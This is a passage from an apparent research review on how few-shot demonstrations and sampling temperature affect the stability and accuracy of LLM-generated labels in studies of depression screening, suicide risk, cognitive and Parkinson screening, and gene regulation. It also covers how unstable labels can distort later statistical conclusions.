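The researchers then tested the stability of GPT with two demonstrations and Gemini with four on 400 other students, with five calls per student at each temperature. GPT's label changed at least once for 15.5% of students at a temperature of zero and 16.5% at 0.1. Gemini's changed for 1.0% and 0.8%. The small differences between the two temperatures could easily be due to chance.

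This comparison changes both the model and the prompt, so it cannot show which made Gemini more stable. A smaller test on 120 students used the same two-demonstration prompt with GPT and Claude, at a temperature of 0.1. Over ten calls, GPT's label changed for 38 students and Claude's for none. The model can matter a great deal even when the demonstrations and temperature are the same.

GPT's labels were unstable mostly for students whose probabilities were close to the cutoff. Yang and colleagues ran GPT ten times for each of 2,258 students at a temperature of 0.1 and took the median of the ten probabilities. The label changed between runs for all 47 students whose median was within 0.05 of the cutoff, but for only 51 of the 1,497 whose median was at least 0.20 away. Near the cutoff, even a small change in probability, such as from 0.48 to 0.52, changes the label. Gemini gave no student a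 median within 0.05 of the cutoff.

Over those ten calls, GPT's label changed for 23.6% of the students, but a majority vote raised its macro-F1 score only from 0.730 to 0.734, a gain that could be due to chance. Students near the cutoff are hard to classify, so a vote may settle on one label without making it much more likely to be correct. A clinic could have staff review the borderline cases instead. Reviewing everyone within 0.20 of the cutoff would catch 90% of the unstable labels, but staff would have to review a third of the students. With a margin of 0.10, they would review 8% and catch 31%.

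### Suicide risk, with both settings varied

In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings in automated suicide risk*, Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) varied the prompt and the temperature in the same experiment. They used 100 counselling histories of female users of krisenchat, a German text service for young people in crisis. Four trained raters had marked 16 risk factors, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt, as present or absent. The weighted total places a person at low, moderate, high or very high risk, and the researchers sampled 25 histories from each level.

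Mixtral-8x7B rated the same 16 factors with a zero-shot prompt, a few-shot prompt and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Each prompt ran 30 times at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0. The few-shot prompt contained positive and negative examples, but the article's text does not state how many. The model read at most five retrieved excerpts from each history, so it may have missed evidence that the raters saw.

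The researchers scored each risk level separately. Sensitivity is the share of histories at a level that the model correctly assigned to it, and specificity is the share of all other histories that the model correctly left out of it. For low risk at a temperature of zero, sensitivity was 0.93 with the zero-shot prompt and 0.50 with the few-shot prompt, while specificity was 0.49 and 0.92, respectively. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.71 for both prompts.

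Although the averages were equal, the model labelled about half of the people at moderate or greater risk as low risk without demonstrations, compared with 8% with them. A false positive here is a person wrongly labelled low risk, so the main benefit of the higher specificity would be fewer missed cases. Thomas and colleagues instead describe it as a way to avoid unnecessary interventions.

At the higher risk levels, demonstrations instead raised sensitivity, from 0.05 to 0.48 for high risk and from 0.06 to 0.31 for very high risk, and lowered specificity. This would happen if the demonstrations led the model to mark more risk factors as present, which would raise the total and move people towards the higher levels.

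The next table shows the effect of temperature. Agreement is given as Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Fleiss' kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

| Risk level and prompt | Agreement at 0 | Agreement at 1.0 | Balanced accuracy at 0 | Balanced accuracy at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, zero-shot | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Low, few-shot | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
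| Moderate, zero-shot | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Moderate, few-shot | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| High, zero-shot | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| High, few-shot | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Very high, zero-shot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Very high, few-shot | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Raising the temperature lowered agreement in every row but one, while balanced accuracy stayed almost the same. The rise from 0.59 to 0.67 for high risk is not good evidence that a higher temperature helps, because the confidence intervals overlap widely. The zero-shot prompt had perfect agreement on very high risk, but its sensitivity at that level was 0.06 at every temperature, so all 30 runs missed nearly everyone.

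The experiment tested each prompt at each temperature, so it also shows that the effect of demonstrations on agreement depended on temperature. At temperature zero, the few-shot and zero-shot prompts both gave almost identical labels in every run. At 1.0, the few-shot prompt was more stable than the zero-shot prompt for low risk but much less stable for high risk. Agreement fell most with the step-by-step prompt, from 0.98 to 0.27 for moderate risk, which fits the earlier evidence that longer outputs are less stable.

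The accuracy figures understate the effect of temperature on a single run, because Thomas and colleagues scored a majority vote over 30 runs, which can be right even when many of the runs are wrong. A service that called the model once per person at a temperature of 1.0 could have been less accurate than the table suggests.

Even at its best, the model was not accurate enough to use alone. The human raters also found some risk levels difficult. Their agreement was 0.91 for low risk but only 0.63 for high risk, which limits how closely any model could match them.

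### Where demonstrations helped in other clinical tasks

Demonstrations improved the scoring of a memory-clinic test in Kleiman (2026), *Evaluating large language model performance and reliability in scoring picture description tasks*. In the test, a person describes a drawing of a kitchen in which a boy on a stool reaches for cookies while a sink overflows. Five models read 25 transcripts and decided whether each speaker had mentioned 22 details. The few-shot prompt added two sample transcripts, with answers to questions that people often find confusing. Average errors per transcript fell from 1.58 to 1.25, close to the human raters' 1.20.

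These demonstrations conveyed rules that the questions alone left unclear, such as whether "the kid's going to fall off the stool" also counts as saying that the stool is tipping. Most models and some of the raters still answered that question incorrectly. Llama 3's error rate on the stool item was high but stable, with six errors in each of three runs.

Kleiman concludes that the models were more reliable than people, with an intraclass correlation of 0.89 to 0.96 across three runs, compared with 0.35 across three human raters. This favours the models, because it compares three runs of one model with three different people. A fairer test would have one person score the transcripts three times. The low human figure also makes the raters' disagreement seem larger than it was, since raters who each depart from the consensus on 1.2 of 22 details can differ from one another on at most 2.4 of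 them, or 11%.

Results were more mixed when models diagnosed the speaker. In Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Model Adaptation Strategies in Speech-Based Cognitive Screening*, nine models classified speakers as cognitively impaired or unimpaired from their descriptions of the same drawing. The prompts contained 2 to 12 demonstrations, half from each group, and the final test had 71 speakers. Random demonstrations barely improved on a zero-shot prompt. Demonstrations close to the average of their group worked best for five of the nine models, including GPT-4o, which reached an F1 score of 0.81.

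That way of choosing demonstrations did not carry over to a second dataset of 205 people with normal cognition or mild impairment. The researchers report that demonstrations similar to the new transcript generally worked best there. GPT-4o scored 0.80 with two such demonstrations and lower with more.

The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper gives Llama 3.1 8B's zero-shot score as 0.65 in one place and 0.55 in another. Its best few-shot score was 0.72. Fine-tuning on labelled transcripts helped the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, much more than demonstrations did. It scored 0.83 after fine-tuning and 0.73 with its best set of demonstrations.

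Shin, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Parkinson Disease Diagnosis*, found little room for improvement in classifying patients from clinical data. They converted ten clinical measurements, including movement scores and brain-scan results, into text and asked seven models whether each of 122 people had Parkinson disease or was healthy. The prompts contained up to three pairs of demonstrations, and each model labelled every person 30 times. Three models reached a macro-F1 score of 0.987 with two or three pairs. GPT-4o's best score was 0.961, without demonstrations, and logistic regression scored 0.960.

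The best models misdiagnosed one person, and logistic regression misdiagnosed three. When the researchers asked for a three-sentence explanation after the diagnosis, the best number of demonstrations changed from none to one pair for GPT-4o and from one pair to none for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Differences of one or two people are too small to show that either number of demonstrations is better.

At each model's best setting, the diagnosis changed across the 30 runs for at most two of the 122 people. The measurements separate the two groups well, so few cases were probably close calls for the models. A later table counts all 122 diagnoses as unstable but lists only one or two people per model, which looks like a mistake.

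Shin and colleagues reviewed four of the people with the most unstable labels and found no borderline clinical measurements. An unstable label therefore does not reliably indicate that a patient's condition is ambiguous, although four people are too few to settle the point.

### Temperature in gene regulation and speech screening

A lower temperature can make mostly wrong answers more repeatable. Noel, Hsiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models for identifying transcription factor regulatory interactions*, asked four models whether particular proteins activate or repress particular genes, with "unknown" also allowed as an answer. The models received 1,281 protein-gene pairs in four categories, without demonstrations, ten times at the default temperature and ten times at zero.

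Setting the temperature to zero generally made the results more reproducible but slightly lowered balanced accuracy. At the default temperature, GPT-4o averaged 45.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44.8%, compared with 33.0% for random guessing among the three answers. GPT-4o's accuracy still varied between runs when the researchers fixed both the seed and the temperature. Noel and colleagues judged reproducibility by how much the scores varied, which can miss changes in individual answers. They also found that removing "please" from the prompt raised Llama 3's accuracy, so a repeatable answer may still depend on incidental wording.

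In the speech study, Taherinezhad and colleagues ran three small models five times per transcript at temperatures of 0 and 0.5 and took a majority vote. All the prompts contained demonstrations with written reasoning. On the final test, the higher temperature lowered the scores of both Llama models but raised Ministral 8B's from 0.67 to 0.71. The test had only 71 speakers, so a difference of that size amounts to a few people, and the test gives no clear reason to prefer either temperature.

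### Small samples, selected settings and changing models

Some of the reported advantages come partly from how the researchers selected their settings. Shin and colleagues tried at least eight combinations of layout and number of demonstrations per model and reported the one that scored highest on the test group. Even if all the combinations were equally accurate, the highest score would tend to overstate their true accuracy. On 31 people recruited later, the models made between one and five errors, and logistic regression again made three. Taherinezhad and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the number of demonstrations on a separate group of 50 speakers, but the number that works best in a group that small may not work best for other speakers.

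The confidence intervals account for how the scores might change with different students or patients, but not for how they might change if another researcher picked different demonstrations. Yang and colleagues used one fixed set for each number of demonstrations, and Kleiman wrote both sample transcripts specifically to cover difficult cases.

Models can also change or disappear during a study. Noel and colleagues had to replace Gemini 1.0 Pro with Gemini 2.0 Flash for their second dataset. Yang and colleagues compared labels from April and August 2026 and found agreement of 96.8% for GPT and 98.3% for Gemini, so those two services changed little in that time. Most of the other models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates may not apply to current models.

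Only the suicide-risk study compared zero-shot and few-shot prompts at more than one temperature, and it used a single model. Taherinezhad and colleagues tested three models with between 2 and 12 demonstrations at two temperatures, but without a zero-shot prompt. Yang and colleagues varied the temperature only after fixing the prompts, and the difference between 0 and 0.1 is very small. To separate the effects of few-shot prompting and temperature, a study would need several randomly chosen sets of demonstrations, a zero-shot prompt with the same instructions, and repeated runs of each at two or more temperatures. It should also score single runs, since most users label each item only once.

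### How unstable labels alter later statistics

Researchers often use labels as data for a further analysis, such as a comparison of two groups. Suppose the restaurant owner wants to know whether customers complain more at dinner than at lunch and has 200 reviews of each. In truth, 60 dinner reviews and 40 lunch reviews are negative. The model finds 80% of the negative reviews and wrongly labels 10% of the others negative. If it makes errors at the same rate in both groups, the expected difference in the labels is

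$$d_{\text{observed}} = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1) \times d_{\text{true}}$$

which here is 0.7 times 10 points, or 7 points. The table adds a second run in which a few labels change.

| Labels | Negative at dinner | Negative at lunch | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 40 | 10 points | 0.02 |
| Model, one run | 62 | 48 | 7 points | 0.12 |
| Model, another run | 66 | 46 | 10 points | 0.03 |

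At the usual threshold of 0.05, one run shows no significant difference and the other does. This can happen when the two runs differ on only six of the 400 labels. In the depression study, GPT's label changed at least once for 62 of 400 students at a temperature of zero. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel out, but a net shift of six labels is quite possible.

If greedy decoding were perfectly repeatable, the owner would get the same p-value every time. But the conclusion could still depend on how the model resolved a few near-ties, which it might resolve differently with another set of demonstrations.

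Stable errors are more harmful when they are more common in one group than in the other. Among the 2,186 students in the depression study, GPT with two demonstrations had a specificity 6.6 percentage points lower for women than for men. If 24.4% of each group truly screened positive and the model's sensitivity were equal for both, the extra false positives would still make the rate appear about 5 points higher among women, and repeating the run would reproduce this false difference.

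Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) use the
term "LLM hacking" in *Large Language Model Hacking* for wrong conclusions that result from a researcher's choice of model, prompt or temperature, whether or not the researcher meant to influence the result. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social-science studies with 18 models, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The conclusions were wrong for about one in three hypotheses with the strongest models and about half with small ones. More accurate models reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and the risk was greater when the true effect was small.

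These choices also make deliberate manipulation easy. A researcher can try several prompts and report only the one that gives a significant result. Setting the temperature to zero would not reveal this, since anyone who reran the chosen prompt would probably get much the same labels.

*Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg, 2024) describes a method that treats repeated runs of one prompt, or runs of reworded prompts, like different human coders and calculates how well they agree. A low score across reworded prompts suggests that the labels depend on the wording. The method cannot detect errors that every version shares, such as lower specificity for women.

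To find shared errors, a researcher has to compare the model's labels with human ones. The restaurant owner could label a random selection of lunch and dinner reviews by hand and estimate the model's sensitivity and specificity for each group. If both rates are the same for lunch and dinner, dividing the observed difference of 7 points by 0.7 gives the true difference of 10. The corrected figure is less certain than one from 400 correct labels, because the error rates are estimates.
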